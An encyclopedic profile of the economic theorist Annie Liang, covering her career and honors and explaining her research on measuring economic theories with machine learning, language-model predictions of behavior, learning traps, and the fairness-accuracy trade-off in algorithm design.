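# Annie Liang: economic theorist of machine learning and algorithmic decisions

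## Who is Annie Liang, and how did her career develop?

Annie Liang is an economic theorist at Northwestern University, where she is an associate professor of economics and holds a secondary (courtesy) post in computer science. Economic theorists build mathematical models of how people choose, learn and respond to one another. Most of Liang's models concern data and the people or algorithms that draw conclusions from it.

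Liang uses machine learning (methods by which computers find patterns in data) to judge or improve economic theories, by comparing a theory's predictions with what an algorithm can predict from the same data. She also uses economic theory to study algorithms and data. The University of Pennsylvania's Warren Center, which profiled her while she taught at the university, said this second area needed work. Computer scientists and lawyers had already pointed to harms such as bias and lost privacy, it explained, but economic theorists had largely not studied what happens to incentives once institutions start to rely on big data and prediction algorithms.

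Both directions share some vocabulary from statistics. Take a hospital that wants to predict which patients need treatment, and that has each patient's age, blood pressure and past admissions on file. Each of these is a covariate: a recorded fact about a person or case that someone uses to predict an outcome. The hospital can later compare its predictions with what happened and assign a loss to each gap, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Prediction error is the average of these losses, so a hospital that gets 15 patients in 100 wrong has a prediction error of 0.15. (If it counted a missed illness as worse than a needless treatment, the same 15 mistakes could produce a different figure.)

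A doctor can read and argue with a rule such as "treat everyone over 70 with high blood pressure". A black-box algorithm is a prediction method whose internal rule people cannot easily interpret, perhaps because it combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody could put into a sentence. It may well have a lower prediction error than the simple rule, but it gives the doctor, or an economist, no explanation of why some patients need treatment and others do not.

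### From MIT to Northwestern

Liang earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011. She first encountered game theory, the study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, in a class with the economist Glenn Ellison. She told the Warren Center that it was the first class she had taken that presented its material "not as fact but as a set of still evolving perspectives". Looking back, she found it special that economic theory was young enough for fundamental questions to remain open.

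Liang worked for the theorist Jerry Green in the summer of 2011 and began a doctorate at Harvard the same year. As a teaching fellow, she assisted Eric Maskin and then Green in the graduate theory course, and David Laibson, Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer in a course on psychology and economics. On her CV for the academic job market, she listed theory as her primary field and behavioral economics and machine learning as secondary fields. She received her PhD in 2016 with a thesis titled "Economic Theory and Statistical Learning".

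Liang then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England and was an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2020. She taught advanced game theory at Harvard in the fall of 2020 and joined Northwestern in 2021, at first as an assistant professor of both economics and computer science. There she has taught the economics of data to economics undergraduates and "Theory of Data and Decisions" to computer science students.

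Northwestern gave Liang tenure in 2024, and her later CV dates the courtesy post from the same year. By then she had published in four of the five journals that economists usually rank highest: the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Her rank has not changed since. Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Computer Science at EC'26* (2026) gives the same two titles, and Northwestern University's faculty list has her as an associate professor.

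### The job-market paper

*Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians* (Liang 2016) was Liang's job-market paper, the study that a new economics PhD presents to departments that might hire her. It challenged the common prior, a standard assumption in game theory that all players start from the same beliefs about whatever they do not know. Under that assumption, people who see the same evidence must reach the same conclusion, yet investors and forecasters openly disagree about public earnings announcements and inflation. Liang therefore modeled the players as statisticians who see the same data and share knowledge of which interpretations are plausible, but may interpret the data with different models. In her example, two farmers decide whether to switch to a new grain. Keeping the old grain yields 1/2 and switching alone yields 0. If both switch, each gets 1 if the new crop does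 well in their region and −1 if it does badly. They have seen n trials of the crop elsewhere, and they know that it thrives within one unbroken range of conditions, but not where that range ends. If only rainfall matters, trials fall evenly across all possible levels, the crop thrives in the middle half of them, and the farmers live at the exact center, then one success in a drier place and one in a wetter place ensure that every model that fits the data predicts success at home. The chance of having both is 1 − 2(3/4)ⁿ + (1/2)ⁿ, or about 56 percent after five trials and 89 percent after ten. Until then, some plausible model predicts failure, and an optimistic farmer may keep the old grain because he suspects that his neighbor is not optimistic.

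A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing their own choice alone, and it is strict if any player who did so would lose. Liang proved that, as data accumulate, the probability that an equilibrium survives this kind of disagreement approaches one if and only if the equilibrium is strict. The result requires the plausible models to converge on the truth together. How much data the players need depends on how much they would lose by changing their choices, how far the models diverge and, in many cases, how many covariates matter. Players have more room to disagree about a crop that depends on soil and light as well as rain.

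Liang later posted a reworked version, *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019), and revised it again in July 2020. One example is a market in which a seller pays a fee to meet a buyer. A common prior rules out trade there, because a buyer and seller with identical beliefs have no disagreement about a good's value to profit from. Liang considered a case in which each good has ten attributes and both sides have seen the values of only 20 goods. With 99 percent probability, the data allow at least one set of beliefs under which it is reasonable for the seller to enter. The probability that entry is reasonable under every permitted set of beliefs is zero. She treats the interval from 0 to 0.99 as a measure of how confident an outside analyst should be in predicting entry, and an interval this wide supports very little confidence. With enough data, the upper figure also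 falls to zero, which matches the common-prior result. The market is stylized and its numbers are not estimates for any real market, but the example isolates a source of disagreement other than private information. Liang still counted the paper among her working papers after she received tenure.

Her other student work also borrowed from statistics. In one paper, Liang considered people who make inconsistent choices, which may be because their preferences change with the context or because they make mistakes. Her method looks for the set of preference orderings that best fits the choices, with a penalty for each extra ordering so that random mistakes are not counted as new preferences. The probability that it recovers the correct number of orderings approaches one exponentially fast as the data grow, though it cannot reliably recover the orderings themselves.

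### Collaborators

Liang listed four Harvard professors as her references on the job market: Drew Fudenberg, Jerry Green, David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan. In her job-market paper, she thanked all four for their continual advice and called Fudenberg's guidance essential. Fudenberg and Mullainathan also became her co-authors. She wrote her first paper with Mullainathan as a student, with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg as the third author. It introduced a theory's "completeness", a measure of how much of the predictable variation in behavior the theory captures. She and Fudenberg went on to study how people play a game the first time they encounter it.

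The table groups her co-authors by subject. It draws on Liang's CV, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, and Northwestern University's *Faculty Publications 2026* (2026).

| Line of work | Co-authors |
|---|---|
| Testing economic theories with machine learning | Drew Fudenberg, Sendhil Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Wayne Gao, Isaiah Andrews, Lihua Lei, Chaofeng Wu |
| Learning from several sources of information | Xiaosheng Mu, Vasilis Syrgkanis |
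| Data and incentives | Erik Madsen |
| Fairness and accuracy of algorithms | Jay Lu, Xiaosheng Mu, Kyohei Okumura, Eric Auerbach, Max Tabord-Meehan |
| Strategic complexity | Jeffrey Ely, Benjamin Golub, Chaofeng Wu |
| AI systems and people | Drew Fudenberg, Jay Lu, Wayne Gao, Sukjin Han, Andrei Iakovlev, Benjamin Golub, Marciano Siniscalchi |

Several of these people have worked with her on more than one subject. Mu worked with her on learning traps, in which people keep returning to poor sources of information, and then on the fairness-accuracy frontier, which describes the best trade-offs open to the designer of an algorithm. Lu worked with her on fairness and then on the ownership of creative work in the age of AI. Gao first helped her measure how much behavior a theory rules out, and later how well language models predict what people do. Fudenberg, whose guidance she had acknowledged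 a decade earlier, wrote a 2025 paper with her about delegating decisions to an AI system whose aims are unknown. She alone wrote her paper on AI clones, which are software copies that stand in for a person.

### Honors and professional service

Liang's largest award is a CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the foundation's most prestigious honor for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Annie Liang Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2022), the grant provides $408,451 from 2022 to 2027 for three projects. In the first, Liang planned to study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. In the second, she would compare how well black-box methods and economic models carry over to new settings. The third concerned social media during periods when norms about what people may say are changing and users may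 post opinions that differ from their own.

The first project led to an article in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026, and the second to a 2025 conference paper. Her dblp page listed no paper on the third in February 2026, though dblp does not cover everything economists write. From 2019 to 2022, she and the economist Aislinn Bohren held an earlier NSF grant for research on learning from diverse sources and models.

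Liang received two honors from fellow theorists. The Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory (SAET) made her an Economic Theory Fellow in 2022. SAET's *Economic Theory Fellows* gives the main qualification as having "substantially advanced economic theory" and lists Ellison, Fudenberg, Green and Maskin among the fellows. In 2023 she won a seat on the council of the Game Theory Society, an international association that promotes research and teaching in game theory. According to the society's *The Society*, members elect the council for staggered six-year terms. Michihiro Kandori, the society's president, put 22 candidates to the vote in *Elections to the Council of the GTS 2023* and announced ten winners, including Bohren and Golub, in *Elections to the council*.

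In 2021, SIGecom, the professional group behind the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), chose Liang's paper with Fudenberg and Gao on the restrictiveness of theories as the exemplary paper of the conference's artificial intelligence and computation track. EC is the main meeting place of economics and computer science. According to SIGecom's *EC Best Paper Awards*, the conference has given exemplary-paper awards since 2019 to celebrate the field's diversity and interdisciplinarity. They are separate from its best-paper prize. In 2019, the University of Pennsylvania gave Liang its Kravis award for outstanding undergraduate teaching in economics. The award normally goes to one tenured and one untenured teacher a year, and the other recipient was Jesús Fernandez-Villaverde.

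Liang has also worked to bring economists and computer scientists together. In 2018 she organized a conference on the economics of data at the University of Pennsylvania with Michael Kearns and Rakesh Vohra, and a workshop on predictive game theory at Northwestern with Jason Hartline. She helped run three workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, including one on economic policy in 2020 and two in 2021, on strategic behavior and on human and machine decisions. She served on EC's program committee from 2017 to 2020, chaired workshops there from 2020 to 2022, and was a senior member of the committee from 2021 to 2024.

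For its July 2026 meeting in Rome, the same conference accepted 290 of 1,115 papers. Four of them were Liang's, all about AI. Northwestern Engineering announced that she would also be a panelist at a workshop on using incentives to align AI systems with human aims, and would give the plenary talk on the final day, "What Can Economic Theory Say About AI?"

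## How has she used machine learning to test economic theories?

A forecaster who could tell from past returns whether a stock would rise or fall, and was right 55 percent of the time, would be doing strikingly well. An astronomer with the same success rate for the Earth's movements would be doing very badly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used this contrast to argue that a theory's prediction error means little until one knows the lowest error that anyone could reach with the same covariates. Liang and her co-authors therefore measure completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive prediction that a theory captures:

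completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best attainable error)

Suppose random guessing has an error of 0.40, a theory has an error of 0.25 and the best possible rule has an error of 0.20. The theory removes 0.15 of the 0.20 that the best rule removes, so it is 75 percent complete. Most of its remaining error is noise that no theory could predict from these covariates.

To estimate the lowest attainable error, they use a lookup table that predicts, for each combination of covariates, the average or most common outcome in the data. The table contains no theory, but with enough observations of each combination, no other rule using the same covariates can do much better. They fit the table and the theories on nine tenths of the data, test them on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has been used for testing.

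### Lotteries, games and coin flips

The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2022. The 2019 draft applies the measure to three problems, starting with how people value risk. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest sure payment they would take in place of each of 50 two-prize lotteries. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout, which gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, which accounts for people's dislike of risk, cuts the error only to 99.67 and is 11 percent complete. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, also accounts for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. Its error is 67.38, against 65.58 for the lookup table, so it is 95 percent complete.

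Nearly all of CPT's remaining error arises because different people put different values on the same lottery. A better formula using only the two prizes and their probabilities would hardly help, but new covariates might. When Liang and her co-authors sorted subjects into three groups by how they had valued five other lotteries, the lookup table's error fell to about 55.

They also examined games in which two people, playing for the first time, each pick one of three actions. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players differ in how far they think ahead. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to random play, and players at higher levels reply to a mix of those below them. The model mispredicted 49 percent of choices in one set of games and 44 percent in another. The lookup table's error was also lower on the second set (34 percent against 41),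 so the model's completeness was nearly the same on both, at 68 and 67 percent. In games where the level-1 action was much better than the alternatives against random play, completeness was 97 percent.

For the last problem, 471 people online made up strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random. People tend to expect heads and tails to even out, and two existing theories use this mistake to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. They were only 10 and 14 percent complete. (The draft's introduction puts the better one at 24 percent, but the prediction errors in its results give 14.) Both figures fall within the 10 to 15 percent that Liang had given on her graduate CV. A lookup table that used only the number of heads so far was 59 percent complete, so both theories miss much of what can be predicted from a simple count.

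A completeness score applies to one set of covariates and one data set. CPT might do worse on lotteries with more prizes, for example. A lookup table also needs many observations of each combination of covariates, which laboratory experiments can supply but most other data cannot. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that researchers can instead use a flexible algorithm's error to approximate the lowest attainable error. If the algorithm's error is well above that minimum, the theory will look more complete than it is.

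### Restrictiveness

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) could be 95 percent complete because it describes how people treat risk, or because its adjustable parameters let it fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) separates the two explanations by fitting theories to made-up data.

For the 25 lotteries that offered gains, they drew random valuations that obey a few common-sense rules: a lottery is worth something between its two prizes, and better prizes or better odds never make it worth less. For each made-up data set, they found the parameters that brought CPT closest to the data, then divided the remaining distance by the naive rule's distance. Restrictiveness is the average of this ratio, here over 100 data sets. It is 0 for a theory that can fit anything and 1 for a theory that does no better than the naive rule.

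CPT scored 0.29, meaning it was 71 percent complete on data that no human had produced. Its 95 percent completeness on the real data therefore counts only modestly in its favor. (Liang's 2025 article gives the score as 0.28.) The table compares CPT with simpler versions of it and with three models of first-time play.

| Theory | Free parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
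| *Lotteries* | | | |
| CPT | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| CPT with probability weighting only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |
| *First-time play* | | | |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Some completeness scores differ from those in the 2019 draft because the tasks differ. The lotteries here include only gains, and the game models have to predict the frequency of each action rather than a single choice.

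Dropping one parameter from CPT lowers its completeness by four points but makes it much more restrictive, which suggests that the way people weigh probabilities matters more than the curvature of their utility. Among the game models, logit level-1 assumes that people respond to random play but make mistakes, less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. It is both more complete and more restrictive than the cognitive hierarchy model. Adding higher levels of reasoning to it barely raises its completeness, so first-time play in many of these games may involve little strategy.

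The score depends on which made-up data the analyst counts as conceivable. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the random distribution, CPT's score averaged 0.30 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Its score rose to 0.50 for lotteries with three prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for the theory.

Other researchers have since built on these measures. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses completeness and restrictiveness as complementary tests. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) accounts for flexibility within the completeness score. Liang's measure uses a theory's best-fitting parameters, while the newer one averages over a probability distribution of the theory's predictions. A theory that allows many badly fitting parameter values therefore gets a lower score.

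### Transfer performance

Economists often estimate a theory on one group of people and use it to predict the behavior of another. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared how well economic theories and black-box algorithms predict behavior in a new group. They collected lottery valuations from 44 groups of subjects in 14 earlier papers. The two black-box algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives more weight to similar past cases.

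When they trained and tested the methods on the same group, each algorithm had a lower error than both expected utility and CPT in 38 of the 44 groups. CPT's error was on average only 1.06 times that of the random forest.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. To make errors comparable across groups, they divided each error by the lowest error any of the methods could reach when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means no loss. CPT and the random forest both scored 1.02 at the 5th percentile, but at the 95th the random forest did much worse, scoring 6.42 to CPT's 2.62.

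These ranges also serve as forecasts for a group not yet studied. If r of n groups are used for training and the range runs from the 1 − τ percentile to the τ percentile, the next score falls inside it with probability at least 2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1. Here n is 44, r is 1 and τ is 0.95, which gives about 81 percent. The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones, but Andrews and colleagues also derive weaker guarantees for when it does not.

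The algorithms' flexibility, which could lead them to learn quirks of the training group, cannot fully explain why they transferred less well, since CPT is also very flexible. Moreover, in one study that covered 30 countries, where nearly all the groups had valued the same 27 lotteries, the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. The algorithms fell behind when the lotteries changed.

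A stylized example from the paper illustrates the difference. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit this perfectly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. People value a second lottery, which pays $20 with probability 1/10 and $10 otherwise, at $11. The fitted utility function predicts about $10.80 for it, while the tree still predicts $3.

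The economic theories also transferred better when the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as a separate setting. The gap narrowed when they trained on three groups instead of one, so more varied training data might narrow it further. The evidence covers one kind of decision and two algorithms, and Liang says more empirical work is needed to learn how far the finding extends.

### From a successful algorithm to a better theory

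These measures evaluate theories but do not show how to improve them. In "Predicting and Understanding Initial Play" (*American Economic Review*, 2019), Fudenberg and Liang used an algorithm to find out what a theory was missing. They started with games from earlier laboratory experiments and the level-1 model, in which each player chooses the best response to random play. The algorithm predicted play better than the leading economic models did. Liang recounts that she and Fudenberg then examined the games where the algorithm was right and the economic model was wrong.

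In those games, people chose as if they disliked risk. Suppose one action pays 30 whatever the opponent does, and another pays 100 against one of the opponent's three actions and nothing against the other two. The second pays about 33 on average against random play, so the level-1 model predicts it, but a cautious player takes the 30. Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the model. The new version matched the algorithm's accuracy on the existing data and still explained the choices in terms people can understand. It also predicted well in new games, including some that other researchers tested later.

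Games that experimenters pick may share features that make a theory look more accurate than it is. Fudenberg and Liang therefore trained another algorithm to predict how well the level-1 model would do on a given game, generated many new games, and selected those where the algorithm predicted that the model would do poorly. People then played 200 of these games online. The level-1 model predicted their choices poorly, but the choices were not random. In some kinds of game, equilibrium theory described the most common choice better.

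"To improve on a model, we should know where it goes wrong," Liang writes in the 2025 article, which sets out her view of what machine learning can add to theory. She thinks a theory that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be worth more than an algorithm that is very accurate in one, because the theory lets people apply what they learn in one setting to others. She therefore does not think economists should simply adopt whichever method predicts best. Algorithms can instead show how much a theory misses and help researchers work out what is missing. For example, Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita found that a standard model of learning in a repeated game was only about 30 percent complete. They examined which covariates their algorithms relied on and discovered that players sort their actions into two classes and avoid repeating themselves within a class. Once they added this habit to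 the model, it predicted as well as the best algorithm.

Liang also sees room for using machine learning and theory together. In prospect theory, for example, an algorithm can learn from data how people value money and weigh probabilities, while the theory fixes how the two combine. Researchers would then need to measure how much less restrictive the theory becomes, as well as how much more accurate. By September 2025, she had not seen full automation. In the studies she reviews, people still had to turn the algorithm's output into a hypothesis. She thought large language models might take over this step, but considered it an open question whether they could go beyond the literature they were trained on.

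### What is a language model's prediction worth?

A language model can predict behavior without any data from the survey or experiment at hand. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measure the value of such predictions by an equivalent sample size, the number of real observations a chosen algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model.

1. Turn each person's covariates into a short description, ask the language model to predict the outcome, and calculate its average error.
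2. Pick a comparison algorithm and a training size N. Split the data into blocks of N people, train the algorithm afresh on each block, test it on everyone outside the block and average the errors.
3. Repeat this with larger values of N. The equivalent sample size is the smallest N at which the algorithm's error is no higher than the language model's.
4. To allow for chance, start from the smallest N and test whether the algorithm is still significantly worse. The point at which the test first fails gives a lower bound that holds with 95 percent confidence, provided that more data never make the algorithm worse on average.

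They applied the method to the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023. The survey wave came out in October 2024, which reduces the risk that the answers were in the training data. In a typical prompt, they described a married man of 37 in Tennessee, including his job, schooling, health and religion, and asked whether he owned or rented his home. The table gives the lower bounds for two comparison algorithms, a penalized regression, which shrinks the influence of less useful covariates, and a random forest.

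| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Lower bound against penalized regression | Lower bound against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $12.50 | 20 people | 17 people |
| Homeownership | 24% wrong | 676 people | 590 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 people | 41 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 person | 1 person |

GPT-4 predicted wages about as well as an algorithm trained on 20 observations, and homeownership about as well as one trained on 600. A researcher could therefore match its wage predictions with a very small survey. The smoking result again shows that an error rate means little by itself. GPT-4 was wrong slightly less often about smoking than about homeownership, yet the test could not establish that it beat an algorithm trained on a single person. Presumably most respondents do not smoke, so even a crude guess is usually right.

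The measure depends on the language model, the prompt and the comparison algorithm. A weak algorithm needs more data to match the language model, which makes the language model look better. If the algorithm is too rigid to ever match it, the equivalent sample size is infinite. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend using strong comparison algorithms. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its scores are weak evidence of how well its successors would do.

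In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested whether a language model could write game-theory questions like a professor's. They collected about 150 questions from advanced undergraduate courses at five American universities and had OpenAI's GPT-5 write more, some from a short prompt and some from a long one that warned it that an expert would try to spot its work. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, rewrote every question in the same style and supplied all the solutions, so that wording would not reveal the source. The researchers kept 90 questions of each kind. They asked 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory to judge 40 questions each, and paid them 50 cents for every correct answer.

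The judges were right 50.9 percent of the time, and individually they did no better than chance. Their most common mistake was to take an AI question for a human one. Taken together, though, the 2,680 judgments showed a slight ability to tell the two apart. When the researchers shuffled the "human" and "AI" labels at random many times, only about 1.4 percent of the shuffles matched the judgments as well as the true labels did. Accuracy rose to 53.4 percent among judges who saw solutions and felt at least moderately confident. There was no evidence that judges who didn't see solutions could tell the difference.

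A statistical classifier that used nine measurable features did better, at 67 to 70 percent. Its most predictive feature was the length of the solution relative to the question, because the professors' questions tended to require more reasoning for each word of set-up. Golub and colleagues warn organizations that delegate such work that a teacher who checks AI questions one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, while the course as a whole drifts toward questions that require less of students.

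## Which information should people and algorithms use?

When Liang tests an economic theory, she takes the covariates in the data as given. In her theoretical work, she asks which sources people will choose to learn from, and which facts a regulator should let an algorithm use.

### Learning from several sources

Some sources are valuable only in combination. Suppose researchers want to know the typical dopamine level of people with Parkinson's disease. A scanner responds strongly to dopamine but also to another brain chemical, which distorts the reading by an unknown amount. A second test measures only the distortion, so it can't be used on its own to estimate dopamine. A third test is cruder than the scanner but has no distortion.

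In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, Liang and Mu (2020) worked through an example with this structure. The scanner shows three times the true level plus the distortion, the crude test shows the true level, and every test adds random noise with a variance of 1. Subtracting a distortion test from a scan leaves three times the true level, with a noise variance of 2. Adding two crude tests gives only twice the true level, with the same noise variance. In the long run, researchers who alternate between the scanner and the distortion test therefore gain precision 2.25 times as fast as those who use only the crude test.

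They may never do so. Each researcher runs one test, chosen to learn as much as possible about dopamine right away, and publishes the result. If the initial variance of the distortion is above 8, the crude test is the best choice for the first researcher. Its result provides no information about the distortion, so it is also the best choice for every later researcher. Liang and Mu call this a learning trap.

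Whether traps can occur depends on what they call complementary sets. A set of sources is complementary if unlimited use of all of them would reveal the answer, but unlimited use of only some of them would not. The crude test is such a set by itself, and the scanner and the distortion test form another. The example has two unknowns, the dopamine level and the distortion. If every complementary set has as many sources as there are unknowns, people cannot find the answer without also learning about every distortion. They then end up using the best sources in the best proportions, whatever they believed at first. If a complementary set has fewer sources than there are unknowns, some initial beliefs lead people to use only that set forever, and they are trapped unless it happens to be the best one. (This second half of the theorem assumes that no source merely repeats a combination of a few others.)

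A new source can therefore slow learning. Without the crude test, the researchers would have had to use the scanner and the distortion test together. A funding agency can prevent the trap by paying for studies of the distortion, even if nobody cares about the distortion itself, or by rewarding researchers for what they discover over many studies. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) explains the traps geometrically, showing that the value of combining two sources depends on how close a person's beliefs are to the point where their decision would change.

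*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2019; published in *Econometrica* in 2022) studies a single person who plans ahead. Suppose a governor wants to know the total number of infections in two cities and has a limited number of tests each day. Her uncertainty has a variance of 6 for the first city and 1 for the second, and the two are unrelated. She should send every test to the first city until its variance has also fallen to 1, then split the tests equally. With more cities, she adds them in stages and ends with a constant mix that reflects each city's weight in the total. She can fix this schedule in advance because it does not depend on the test results, the decision she has to make or when she stops testing.

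For two sources, the schedule is optimal for every such decision if and only if the sources' covariances with the total add up to zero or more. This condition always holds when both sources have equal weight. For three or more sources, Liang and her co-authors proved that the schedule is optimal if the sources always substitute for one another, always reinforce one another or are only weakly related. Otherwise, the best plan for a decision tomorrow may conflict with the best plan for a decision next week.

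The people described by the data may also change their behavior. Liang and Madsen (2020), in *Data and Incentives*, studied what happens when a firm such as a car insurer uses one customer's record to judge another. If the insurer learns that two drivers both enjoy extreme sports, one driver's accident suggests that the other is risky too. Each driver's own record then matters less, so both have less reason to drive carefully. If the insurer learns instead that two drivers commute on the same roads, it can separate bad luck, such as a stretch of roadworks, from bad driving. Each record is then better evidence of how that person drives, so both have more reason to take care. If the firm cannot change its terms, using the first kind of information lowers both consumer and total welfare. Using the second kind also leaves consumers worse off, because taking care requires effort, but it raises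 total welfare when the group is small. Liang and Madsen conclude that rules which treat all "big data" alike are too crude.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Even an algorithm that uses its data well may be much more accurate for some people than for others. In *Algorithm Design* (2023), Liang, Lu and Mu studied the choices open to a designer who cares about both accuracy and fairness. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2026, with Kyohei Okumura as a fourth author.

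The model has two groups, Red and Blue. A group error is the prediction error for the members of one group. If all mistakes count equally, an algorithm that misdiagnoses 20 percent of Red patients and 30 percent of Blue patients has group errors of (0.20, 0.30).

One pair of errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The table compares three pairs, assuming the groups are the same size.

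| Group errors (Red, Blue) | Average error | Higher error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.30) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| (0.25, 0.40) | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| (0.30, 0.32) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The pair (0.20, 0.30) dominates (0.25, 0.40), because both errors and the gap are smaller. It does not dominate (0.30, 0.32), where both groups do worse but the gap is only 0.02. A utilitarian, who minimizes the average error, would prefer (0.20, 0.30), as would a follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who minimizes the higher of the two errors. An egalitarian, who minimizes the gap, would choose (0.30, 0.32). All three belong to the class of designers that Liang and colleagues consider, which includes anyone who always prefers a dominating pair.

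The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Its shape depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that each group's own best algorithm gives that group a lower error than the other group. Inputs can be group-balanced when the same fact means different things in different groups. For example, high-income borrowers might move often because they find better jobs, and low-income borrowers because landlords evict them. A lender that treats frequent moves as a good sign will then be more accurate about high-income borrowers, and one that treats them as a bad sign will be more accurate about low-income borrowers.

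With group-balanced inputs, fairness can never justify a choice that raises both errors. Suppose a designer's current algorithm has an error of 0.20 for Red and 0.30 for Blue, and she is considering one with errors of 0.30 and 0.32. She could instead apply Blue's best algorithm to a random share of people and keep the current algorithm for the rest. As she increases that share, Blue's error never rises above 0.30 and ends up below Red's, so at some point it must be exactly 0.02 above Red's. At that point, Blue's error is at most 0.30 and Red's is at most 0.28. This mixture has the same gap as the algorithm she was considering and lower errors for both groups, so no designer in the class should choose that algorithm.

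The argument fails when inputs are group-skewed, because even the algorithm that is best for the worse-off group leaves that group with the higher error. For example, suppose half of each group is ill, and a yes-or-no medical score is right for 75 percent of Red patients and 67 percent of Blue patients. Both groups do best if the hospital follows the score, with errors of about (0.25, 0.33). The hospital can narrow the gap only by sometimes ignoring the score. If it guesses at random for half the patients, the errors are about (0.38, 0.42), and if it guesses for everyone, they are (0.50, 0.50). All these pairs are on the frontier, and an egalitarian would choose the last one.

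Liang and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance whether group-balanced or group-skewed inputs are more common. Inputs may be skewed where hospitals keep more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. If collecting new covariates made the inputs group-balanced, fairness would no longer be a reason to raise both groups' errors.

### When should a regulator ban an input?

The person who cares about fairness often does not choose the algorithm. A hospital may want only the lowest overall error, while a regulator also cares about the gap in error between groups. In a model by Liang and colleagues, the regulator can garble the inputs before the algorithm receives them, by coarsening them, adding noise or removing some. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee entrance test scores as ranges instead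 of exact numbers.

This indirect control can be surprisingly strong, because the regulator can reduce all the covariates to a single recommendation, such as "treat" or "do not treat". The hospital will follow it if doing so produces no more overall error than deciding without any information. The regulator can therefore reach exactly the points on the frontier that meet this condition.

Liang and colleagues show that completely banning group identity as an input makes every regulator in the class strictly worse off if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced, meaning that each group's best algorithm gives it a strictly lower error than the other group. The converse also holds when each group's best algorithm would leave the hospital no worse off than having no information. In those cases, if the inputs are skewed, at least one regulator in the class loses nothing from the ban.

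A regulator who has access to group identity could use it to add noise to only one group's data, without telling the hospital which group each patient belongs to. The hospital's algorithm would then not use group identity, but two patients who differ only in their group could have different chances of treatment. Liang and colleagues leave open how the law should classify this procedure.

Now suppose the regulator may use group identity and is considering a ban on another input, such as a test score. The choice depends on whether the score is decision-relevant for a group. It is if, for some members who have the same values for all the other inputs, the most accurate decision depends on the score.

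- If one group has a higher lowest achievable error than the other without the score, banning the score makes every regulator in the class worse off exactly when the score is decision-relevant for that disadvantaged group.
- If the two groups' lowest achievable errors are equal, the ban makes every regulator worse off exactly when the score is decision-relevant for both groups.

Both conditions concern a regulator who can tailor the use of the score to each group. The paper shows why this matters with an example in which half of the applicants in each group are suitable. The university's only useful information is a test that identifies suitable Red applicants perfectly but is right about only 60 percent of Blue applicants. Using the test lowers the error rate from 0.50 to 0 for Red applicants and from 0.50 to 0.40 for Blue applicants. An egalitarian regulator who cannot use group identity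 will ban the test, since any use of it opens a gap between the groups' error rates. If she can use group identity, she can add noise to Red applicants' scores so that both groups have an error rate of 0.40, which is better for both than the ban.

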